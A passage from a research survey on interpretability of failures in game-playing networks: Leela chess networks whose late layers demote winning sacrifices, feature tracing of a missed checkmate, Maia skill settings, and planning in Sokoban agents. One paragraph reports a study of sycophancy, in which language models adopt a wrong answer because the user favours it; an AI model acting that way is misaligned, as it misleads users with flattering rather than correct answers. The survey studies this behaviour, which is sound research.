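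Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It responds to this pattern later in a line too, not only at the third move. When all three moves go to different squares, patching any one head has little effect. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other lines.

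The network therefore seems to have several partial mechanisms for looking ahead, each suited to certain patterns. It could look ahead well in one position and poorly in another that is equally difficult. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For explaining a mistake, that distinction matters less than whether the network has information about the later move and whether that information affects its choice.

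To study competing lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network must therefore represent something about both lines, and evidence for one can count against the other. The network could therefore reject a winning line it had worked out correctly if the evidence for another line was stronger.

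### A policy from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues had the policies of different layers play against each other, with each policy always choosing its top move. The ratings shown here come from those games.

| Layer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (normal output) | 2268 |

Most of the rating improvement comes in the earliest and latest layers. The rating rises by only 89 points between layers 5 and 10, although the look-ahead experiments show substantial processing there. The lens detects only information that the output head can already use, so it would miss information about a future move if that information hasn't yet reached the first move's squares.

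One puzzle that the network solves shows how much the ranking of moves can change between layers. Black wins by checking with a knight on g3. White has to capture it with a pawn, and a rook then checkmates on h6. Before the first layer, the lens ranks almost any queen move highly. In the early layers, it ranks captures highly. The knight move leads at layer 6 with 26.7%, but by layer 9 a queen check that loses the queen has 49.0%. At layer 12 the rook move leads with 51.7%, although it doesn't work until the knight has drawn the pawn away. The knight move returns to the top at layer 13 and finishes with 87.5%.

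It is common for a move to lead in a middle layer and then drop, but the drop is interesting when the move was right. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the move rankings in the early and middle layers barely correlated with the final ranking, which began to emerge only around layer 12. The probabilities were about equally spread out at every depth. The late layers therefore reorder the moves far more than they sharpen an existing preference.

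### What the network forgets

Sandmann and colleagues searched the same 900,000 puzzles for forgotten ones. They left out puzzles that a weaker network found easy and those that end in checkmate on the first move. They also kept only puzzles where Leela's network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves, so forgetting is common among difficult positions.

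In one of these positions, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows how the probability changes for that capture and for the two quiet queen moves that replace it.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check | 45.7% | 47.9% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
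| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The replacements are bad. Stockfish puts Black almost five pawns behind after either of them.

Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The right first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The filters explain some of this, since puzzles that a weak network can't solve tend to involve sacrifices. But in an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones, so the network does seem to forget sacrifices more than other moves.

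Some cases are more serious than others. In one, the network nearly ties a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate, at 36.0% probability, with a pawn move at 36.1%. In another, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88.0% at layer 10 to 12.1% in the final output, and the two rook moves that overtake it only keep the game level. Sandmann and colleagues also applied the lens to four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages, and every one of them solved some puzzles in an earlier layer but failed them in its final output.

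### Whether the middle layers had solved the puzzle

The right move can rank first in a middle layer even if the network hasn't calculated why it wins. The early layers favour captures, and most of the right moves are captures. In the example above, taking on f1 already ranks first at layer 0, where the policy plays like a beginner and has had almost no opportunity to look ahead. If the later layers are only correcting an early bias toward captures, the network hasn't discarded a solution it had found.

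Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

- **Patching.** The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. By a stricter test, which compared it with the strongest effects from random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching.
- **Cutting one weight.** Zeroing the L12H12 weight that links the third move's square to the first's mattered more than zeroing all the others in the head in 61.6% of puzzles. In the example, it lowered the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%.
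- **Probing.** Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten set, so part of the gap comes from the puzzles themselves.

Patching and cutting had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the right move starting with a lower probability, so it could not fall as far. They conclude that look-ahead works normally and that the failure comes afterwards.

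These tests show that look-ahead raises the probability of the right move, but not that it put the move first. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the single L12H12 weight, the move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. When they also cut the equivalent weight in a layer 13 head, the figure rose to 44.4%.

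Information about the third move can also travel by other paths, so these percentages are minimums. There is therefore good evidence that the network had solved the puzzle by looking ahead in a large minority of these positions. Looking ahead is also plausible in the rest, but a preference for checks and captures could have put the right move first there.

### Where the move loses its lead

Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. The right move ranks first in about 44% of forgotten puzzles at layer 13. It ranks first in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step but in none after that layer's feed-forward step, because a forgotten puzzle is by definition one where the right move does not rank first in the final output.

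The last attention step therefore seems to bring the right move back to the top in many puzzles, and the feed-forward step then pushes it down again. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the override is concentrated in this final feed-forward step. In the other 36.6% of puzzles, the move had already lost its lead before that step. For the queen capture on f1, most of the fall in probability happens between layers 12 and 13, although the capture still leads there.

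The last feed-forward step would be a likely place to find such losses whatever their cause, because its output is far larger than that of any earlier feed-forward step and it changes the whole ranking of moves. Any step that does this will sometimes demote a correct move, so it is important to compare how often it demotes correct moves with how often it promotes them.

Even among difficult tactical positions, the last layer corrects more choices than it spoils. The right move was the top choice at layer 13 in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer moved it to the top in about 5,500. It removed the right move from the top in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. The last layer helps much more in whole games, where it raises the policy's rating from 1670 to 2268. By the Elo formula, a lead of 598 points means an expected score of about 97%.

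Removing the last layer would therefore make the network much weaker. The mechanism that demotes the winning sacrifices is either part of a useful mechanism or is located close to one.

### What the value network sees

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy network chose. This comparison requires running the network again on the position after each move, which is a small amount of outside search, so it does not by itself show that one part of the network identifies the win while another part rejects it.

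The value network underestimates the chance of winning from the puzzle position, giving on average 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move is played, its estimate of a win rises to 75.6%. In the example with the capture on f1, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate with a standard relation between the value of a position and the moves that a player would choose in it:

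V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Here π(m | s) is the policy network's probability for move m in position s, and V(s → m) is the value of the position after that move, from the point of view of the player who made it. On forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value network outputs directly. The right move has an average probability of 16.9%, and the network estimates that it wins 75.7% of the time, so it contributes 12.8 points of the 23.0. The value network seems to estimate how the game will go if the player chooses moves with the policy network's probabilities, including the chance of missing the win.

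The two outputs are therefore consistent, and neither indicates that the network detected a win in the puzzle position. The 97.0% figure is better evidence that a brief search would find the right move, and search does solve nearly all of these puzzles.

Comparing the policy with the training target makes it clearer that the late change is a mistake. The target puts an average of 93.1% of visits on the right move. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the last layer moves the policy away from the target, leaving the output further from it than layer 13's probabilities were. This happens in only 7.3% of solved puzzles.

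### Steering the network towards risk

The network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety, which they call a safety prior. This preference would be right in most games but wrong in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

They first measured how strongly each layer's policy favours safety, using four of Stockfish's scores, which cover the danger to each player's king and the threats each player makes. On ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

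The shift is consistent with a safety prior, but it doesn't show that the network ends up too cautious. Scores for different concepts aren't directly comparable, and the layers that favour attack also play badly, so the shift away from attack may well be part of playing better.

Steering the network's activations is a more direct test. The best result came from pushing the activations after layer 13 in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The solve rate on the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on halves of the set that hadn't been used to choose the steering strength. At the best fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved.

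The table breaks down the result. The numbers of puzzles in its first three rows are approximate and follow from the published percentages.

| Puzzles before steering | Number | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | about 450 | 62.4% solved |
| Not solved at any layer | about 690 | 34.4% solved |
| Solved | about 8,860 | about 1.5% lost |
| Separate forgotten set | 8,595 | 71.7% solved |

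The last row uses the larger set of forgotten puzzles, without the 53 that also appear among the 10,000. Sandmann and colleagues hadn't used this set to choose the direction or strength, so the 71.7% doesn't come from trying many settings and reporting the luckiest result. They also repeated the choice of concept, layer and strength on 200 random halves of the 10,000 puzzles. Every run selected one of the four safety scores, and 180 selected the opponent's threats at layer 13. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect.

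Steering in the early layers worked almost as well. With steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king, the network solved 92.1% of the puzzles, although it failed 186 that it had solved before. In 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probability of the right move stayed close to its usual path through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening what the last layer does, even though it is applied 12 layers earlier. Choosing only recovered puzzles partly guarantees that the last layer won't reject the right move, but the gain could still have come mostly in earlier layers.

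### Whether a preference for safety is the cause

Steering clearly changes the network's decisions, but it is less certain that it does so by removing the cause of the forgetting. By the estimates in the table, roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were ones that no layer had solved. In these positions, the lens detected no earlier solution that a safety prior could have overridden. Steering must also help the network in some other way, perhaps by making it more willing to try sharp moves.

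The success rate is higher on forgotten puzzles, as Sandmann and colleagues' explanation predicts. But the right move may also start out ranked higher in those puzzles, so a general push towards sharp moves could produce the same difference. Separating the two explanations would require comparing forgotten and never-solved puzzles in which the right move starts with the same probability.

Puzzles also favour sharp moves, and 98.3% of the solutions in the forgotten set begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A direction that makes all such moves more likely would solve many puzzles even if it had nothing to do with danger. Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how well each of 31 Stockfish scores separates these moves from the alternatives. Scores that separated them better tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13.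 But three of the four safety scores worked considerably better than this relationship predicted, and the score for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction most. The score for the player's own king worked only slightly better than predicted, and it helped only in the last layers.

A bias toward captures and checks alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But this doesn't show that the network itself represents anything like safety. The scores come from rules that people wrote for Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016, and Sandmann and colleagues used their own judgement to group four of the scores under safety. Many other scores also beat the random directions. The scores describe the board after only one move, so a quiet move can count as safe even if it loses soon afterwards.

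Many of the moves the network prefers to the solution lose. In forgotten puzzles, it gives an average of 27.0% of its probability to moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind, compared with 16.9% for the solution. "Safety" here can therefore only mean that a move looks safe.

The largest gap is how the network implements the safety priors, which Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't described. No one has yet shown which units in the last feed-forward step respond to a sacrifice, what information they use, or why they suppress some winning sacrifices but not others. It would help to compare two positions with the same sacrifice, which wins in one and fails in the other. If the last layer lowers the sacrifice's score by the same amount in both, it is applying a general preference against sacrifices. If it lowers the winning sacrifice's score less, it is using the look-ahead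 but giving it too little weight.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Sandmann and colleagues draw. The network's last layers often demote winning sacrifices that look-ahead had helped to rank first, and making the network less cautious often reverses this. A preference for safe-looking moves probably contributes, but it is still unclear whether it is the main cause and whether it is one preference or many.

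### Similar changes in language models

Late layers can override correct answers in language models too, but they don't always. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that miscount characters even though probes can read the right count from their activations. The late layers suppress the right answer, and in one case almost all of the effect comes from the last feed-forward step, as in many of Leela's forgotten puzzles. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) finds that late layers instead correct errors made in the middle of the network, and that weakening the last 15% of layers exposes those errors again.

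A more recent study, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), examines models that adopt a wrong answer because the user favours it. The probability of the right answer rises sharply after layer 16 when the user gives no opinion, and the probability of the user's answer rises at the same depth when they do. The model represents the opinion before it retrieves an answer, so the right answer doesn't seem to become the most probable one and then get overtaken. The study relies partly on the logit lens, which can't detect an answer until it is in a form the output can use, so the right answer could be present earlier in some other form.

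## One missed checkmate traced feature by feature

Lin and colleagues took a single position that a Leela network gets wrong and traced the features behind each of the leading moves. The experiments on forgotten puzzles cover thousands of positions, but they don't identify the units that lower the network's rating of the right move.

White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7, next to Black's king in the corner. The king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 guards h7. Black's rook on f7 can't take it either, because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. The move is checkmate, but the network gives it a probability of only 28.8%. The network gives 35.8% to a pawn move that captures the knight with check, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

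Search would almost certainly correct this mistake, and even without search such misses are rare. The network solved 99.6% of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles that Lin and colleagues gave it and failed about 80. This mistake is also a typical near miss. Miłosz and colleagues, studying the same network, found that it ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

### From active features to a pathway

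For each layer, Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 attention features, and 30 of each kind are active on any square. With 15 layers and 64 squares, one position therefore has about 57,600 active features to examine.

To build a "reasoning pathway" for a move, the researchers kept the 200 features whose removal changed the move's probability most. They linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%, then grouped features that seemed to have related meanings.

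Different moves in the same position mostly depend on different features. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or 8.39% when the network gave the moves similar probabilities. A change to the network can therefore make it miss one move while leaving most of the features that support another intact.

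### The bishop and the rook

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and take information from the bishop's square. When Lin and colleagues blocked that connection in all three, the checkmate's probability fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, it fell to 0.7%. They conclude that several layers carry the same information about the bishop, so removing any one feature has little effect. The features do have similar output directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. But subtracting twice a feature's contribution reverses it instead of just removing it, so the 0.7% exaggerates how much the move normally depends on these features.

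The rook experiment is easier to interpret. A feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row. It is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook could capture the queen there. The probability the network assigned to the checkmate fell to 9.3%, and four later features related to the attack on h7 dropped to zero. The network therefore accounts for the rook's reach, and does so correctly in this position.

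Neither result explains the mistake, because the facts about the bishop and the rook both favour the checkmate. It is also unclear whether the network represents the move as checkmate or only as a good check. Lin and colleagues label one feature on h7 in layer 13 as marking a square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate. The rule they used to test this label requires only a check, and it held in 64.5% of the cases where the feature was active.

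### The pawn on g2

Lin and colleagues' explanation of the mistake involves White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When they removed the pawn, the network strongly preferred the checkmate. The result was nearly the same when they put the pawn back and ablated a first-layer feature on g2 that detects the player's own pawns. The table gives each move's probability, with its raw score in brackets.

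| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% (2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 1.20% (−0.79) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.61% (−1.42) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

Ablating a pawn detector in the first layer is close to deleting the pawn from the input. The similarity between the last two columns therefore confirms that the feature detects the pawn, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with that information.

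Removing the pawn changed the raw scores of the other two moves more than it changed the checkmate's. The checkmate's score rose by 1.55, while the pawn capture's fell by 4.55 and the queen capture's by 3.37. The checkmate's probability would have risen to about 66% if only its own score had changed, and to about 73% if only the other two had. Any explanation therefore has to account for why the other two scores fell so much.

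Lin and colleagues propose that the network treats its defence as stable because the pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields White's king, and that this makes the network less sensitive to an immediate win. They call this "defensive fixation".

### Small effects along the proposed chain

The first link in this explanation is a layer 10 feature on h3, which Lin and colleagues associate with exchanging queens. Ablating the pawn feature lowers the queen-exchange feature's activation by 37%. Across 1,000 cases, that activation correlated at 0.52 with whether the player's queen was protected, so protection accounts for only about 27% of its variation. When Lin and colleagues steered the queen-exchange feature by subtracting twice its contribution, the checkmate's probability rose by 3.62 percentage points, compared with 61.8 when they ablated the pawn feature.

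The queen capture on d7 is another problem for this explanation. Lin and colleagues argue that if the network represents its queen as unprotected, it should be more likely to move the queen. Steering the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the capture by 2.03 points. But ablating the pawn feature cut that probability from 26.1% to 0.28%, so the pawn feature must affect the move mainly in some way other than through the queen-exchange feature.

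The second link is a layer 8 feature that marks squares where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check. Ablating the pawn feature moves the layer 8 feature's activation from g2 to g7. Lin and colleagues copied the original activation from g2 to g7 while leaving the pawn in place. The probability of the pawn capture on g7 fell from 35.8% to 32.6%, about a tenth of the drop from ablating the pawn feature.

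Many small effects could add up to a large one, particularly if several layers carry the same information. A stronger test would be to ablate the pawn feature and then restore the two later features to their original values. If the proposed chain is correct, the checkmate's probability should fall back towards 28.8%.

Another, simpler explanation is that removing the g2 pawn really does make White's pawn capture on g7 much worse. Black's rook can recapture, and without the g2 pawn it may then attack White's king down the open file while the queen on h3 is unprotected. If so, the network was right to reject the capture, and removing the g2 pawn made the checkmate's competitors worse without correcting any bias in the network. To separate these possibilities, researchers could change the board so that the queen is unprotected but the file stays closed, or the reverse.

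"Defensive" is also an odd word for the move the network prefers, which captures a knight with check. In most forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The two kinds of error may have different causes, and Miłosz and colleagues note that the main work on forgotten puzzles used a smaller Leela network.

### What one position can suggest

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one network, that some features had no clear meaning, and that the labels for some tactical features were right only about 70% of the time. Their sparse features also reproduce the original layers imperfectly, explaining as little as about 60% of the variation in some layers' outputs. The missed checkmate is the only mistake they trace, since the network chooses well in the other positions for which they describe pathways.

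Controls are especially important when the evidence comes from one position. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies a direction for pinned pieces in another chess transformer's activations. A pinned piece can't move without exposing its king to attack. Changing the activations along this direction altered the network's evaluation, but an equally large change along a placebo direction, for the looser pattern of a king in line with a long-range piece, altered it more. The recommended move rarely changed. For the missed checkmate, useful controls would include ablating the pawn feature on White's other pawns.

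Case studies like this one are still a good source of hypotheses. Deleting pieces one at a time would also identify the g2 pawn, but the pathway suggests why the pawn might matter. Those suggestions can be tested, starting with the roughly 80 other mate-in-one failures. If defensive fixation is a real cause, weakening the same later features should help in many of them. The method also has some independent support. In another position, it traced a knight sacrifice on g6 partly to features for a rook attack on h4, which agrees with the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found by patching.

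### Features and skill in Maia-3

Maia-3 uses the same general design as recent Leela networks, but it learns to predict the moves of human players, including their mistakes. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two of its middle layers and obtained 8,192 features. Each activation belongs to a particular square, and knowing the square clarified some features that were hard to understand from the whole board. One feature marks an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row, and another marks squares where a knight can give check. Monroe and colleagues tried to label the first 20 features in each layer and found at least six uninterpretable. The labels come from the positions where each feature is most active, not from changing the features. Monroe and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

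Even a label that has passed a causal test can be wrong. David Litman had concluded that one attention head in the smallest version of Maia-3 detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Ablating the head lowered the raw score of these forks by an average of 2.78 across 100 positions, while no other head in that layer changed it by more than 0.14. *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) describes how Litman then tested other moves. Ablating the head hardly affected pawn forks, and it raised the score of pointless knight moves by 0.78. Litman now thinks the head evaluates knight moves in general. The original experiment was sound, but it covered too few kinds of move to support the label.

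Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can change the skill setting while keeping the board and the network's weights fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study where the network computes its moves. For each skill setting from 700 to 2500, he ablated all 128 attention heads one at a time and calculated

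centre = Σ_l (l · m_l) / Σ_l m_l

where l is the layer number and m_l is the total change in a move's raw score from ablating the heads in that layer, ignoring whether each change was up or down.

The centre moved deeper for every type of move Litman measured. For knight forks of the king and queen, it moved by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest settings. For blunders that let the opponent capture a piece for free, it moved by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network assigned these moves lower probabilities as the setting rose. Growing confidence in a move therefore can't be the only reason the centre moves deeper.

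The centre can get deeper without the same computation moving to a later layer. Suppose ablating the heads in layer 2 changes a move's score by 1, and ablating those in layer 6 also changes it by 1, so the centre is 4. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the centre becomes 5, even though the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed. Litman found something similar for knight forks, where an early head's effect stayed roughly constant while the effects of two later heads grew fourfold to eightfold.

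This shows where computation happens but doesn't explain why the network makes a particular blunder. The measure ignores the direction of each effect, so a head that promotes a blunder counts the same as one that suppresses it. The deeper heads could be the reason blunders are less likely at high settings. Litman's blunders are also the most probable piece-losing moves in positions with a good fork available, and in many of those positions the network plays the fork instead. Explaining a real blunder would require finding which heads favour the bad move over the good one and what information they use.

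Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, come closer to this with Maia-2, an earlier model that also takes a skill setting. They chose positions where it blunders at low settings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the skill setting. Retraining only the output layer, with a separate version for each concept, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the output layer only on activations from the highest skill setting. Amplifying features related to the concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

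The information needed for the better move was therefore usually present when Maia-2 blundered. A layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so these layers aren't a general fix. Jiao and colleagues also caution that the blunders may not originate in the output layer, since the skill setting affects earlier layers. Maia-2's low skill settings are meant to reproduce human mistakes, so Leela's missed checkmates may have a different cause. Retraining Leela's output layer on many missed checkmates and testing it on others would help show whether its final activations already contain the information needed to play them.

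## Failures inside networks that plan: Sokoban, mazes and CoinRun

Without search, Leela's network seems to look about seven moves ahead at most. Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban plan much further. Researchers can read most of the plan from the activations, so they can see it go wrong before the network makes a bad move.

### Sokoban and a network without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

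Two groups have studied a network design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each move. The layers keep their activations from one move to the next, so an unfinished plan carries over. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. It had no built-in planner or program that predicts what a move will do.

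Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on each layer's 32 activations for a square. One probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and adding activations from neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores its plan square by square. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

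Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the network's plan without probes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of a plan. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't explain the difference.

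### How a plan grows

The 2025 study also examined the weights between these channels, which build the plan in four steps:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Each pass through the layers extends these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The weights favour straight lines over turns.
3. When a path hits a wall, the wall produces a negative activation. The same weights carry it back along the path and erase the last few steps, so another route can grow.
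4. If two routes need a box to leave the same square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

It is debatable whether this is search. Bush and colleagues think it is, because the network sometimes starts with a short but impossible route and replaces it with a longer one that works. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. Their later study suggests that the strength of a path's activations serves a similar purpose.

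This mechanism usually finds the shortest route because short paths connect first, but it doesn't measure a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left, it kept the shorter one. The researchers induced this mistake, but it shows how the agent could choose a poor route without misreading anything on the board.

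### Making the agent follow another plan

Bush and colleagues edited the stored plan to test whether it controls the agent. They used 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They steered the agent by adding the probes' direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the probes' direction for moving into the long route at the start of that route.

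With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level the long way in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits of similar size in random directions. The edits induced these errors, since the agent takes the short route without them. The results are still good evidence that the agent acts on its stored plan, and any explanation of its real failures depends on that.

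### Too little time to finish the plan

The agent's clearest failures on its own come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make a bad move look good. In these levels, a corridor has a target on its entrance square, with a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

The agent failed all 200 of these levels. It solved the vast majority when the researchers gave it thinking steps at the start, when it has to stand still while the network keeps running. In a similar set of levels, to solve at least half, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. The probes show the plan growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. Without thinking steps, the agent pushes the near box before the plan reaches the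 entrance.

If that is the cause, supplying the missing piece of the plan should work as well as giving the agent extra time. Bush and colleagues edited the network's representation of the entrance square to indicate that the agent would later step through it into the corridor. With this edit and no thinking steps, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed. The edit contained no instruction about the near box, so the network must have computed that the box had to go elsewhere.

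Editing the entrance was highly successful in the second layer, where directly changing the near box's route worked no better than edits in random directions. In the third layer, changing the box's route worked much better than editing the entrance. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or just after it. The diagnosis is unusually complete because the researchers identified the missing information, supplied it and got the right behaviour. The edit is less useful as a repair than giving the network extra thinking time, because someone has to know in advance which square matters.

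Lack of thinking time also seems to cause some failures on ordinary levels. In the 2024 study, six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, although the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent partly compensates for this by walking in a circle before it touches a box. Every step loses points, but most of these circles seem to give the network time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. Giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles in the first five moves. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent went on to make the same moves it had made after the circle, for at least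 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

### Boards that are too large

Extra thinking steps don't help on very large boards. The researchers built zigzag levels that are simple but long, and the agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares. It failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had.

The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and its output layers can't accept any other size. The researchers replaced those layers with a small probe, which chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. Some failures on large boards could therefore come from the replacement. But the 2025 study found that activations in the plan itself fade as a path gets longer, and on a 40-by-40 board the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

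A simplified calculation shows why this puts a limit on distance. Suppose an activation keeps 80% of its strength with each square. After ten squares it has

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of its original strength. If the weights that pass it on are 1.2 times larger, it keeps 96% per square and 66% after ten. If they are 1.4 times larger, it grows by 12% per square and more than triples. The real network limits its activations and combines many of them, so these numbers are only illustrative.

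Taufeeque and colleagues made this change to the recurrent weights, which update and maintain the plan. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and another type of level up to 40 by 40. The agent makes this failure by itself, and an edit based on the mechanism corrects it within limits. On much larger boards the plan fades again. (The main text of the study gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing on a 40-by-40 board.)

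### Plans that the network doesn't drop

With the weights at 1.4 times their normal size, the plan got stuck in a loop on the wrong path, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The network couldn't erase the loop and try another route. Based on the calculation, a possible reason is that a path that no longer fades can keep itself going even when it is wrong.

The researchers also blocked the erasing step. In one level, the path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network normally erased that path and found another. When they forced the negative activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on plans that the network would normally have weakened, taken from 512 levels. The edit preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. The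 lower figure makes sense because competition between directions also removes imminent moves. The researchers induced both failures, so the experiments show how a bad plan could survive but don't measure how often that happens without intervention.

Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route. In two of the five cases they show, the agent kept to the old route. In all five cases where they instead added a wall across the planned route, the agent found a new one. They conjecture that the network treats some plans as complete and stops searching. The mechanism in the 2025 study would fit this, since a new wall produces the negative activation that erases a path, whereas removing a wall leaves the old path intact and able to suppress competing paths.

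Many of the agent's ordinary choices remain unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can change the plan in ways unrelated to which plan is best. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

A plan can also fail because the agent mispredicts the outcome. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly predicts the outcomes of its plans. In one recorded case, its model rates a plan as successful, but the plan fails when the agent carries it out. In a Sokoban level, the agent stops with only two of the four boxes on targets. The recordings show the agent's own failures but not what went wrong inside the network.

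### An early attempt in CoinRun

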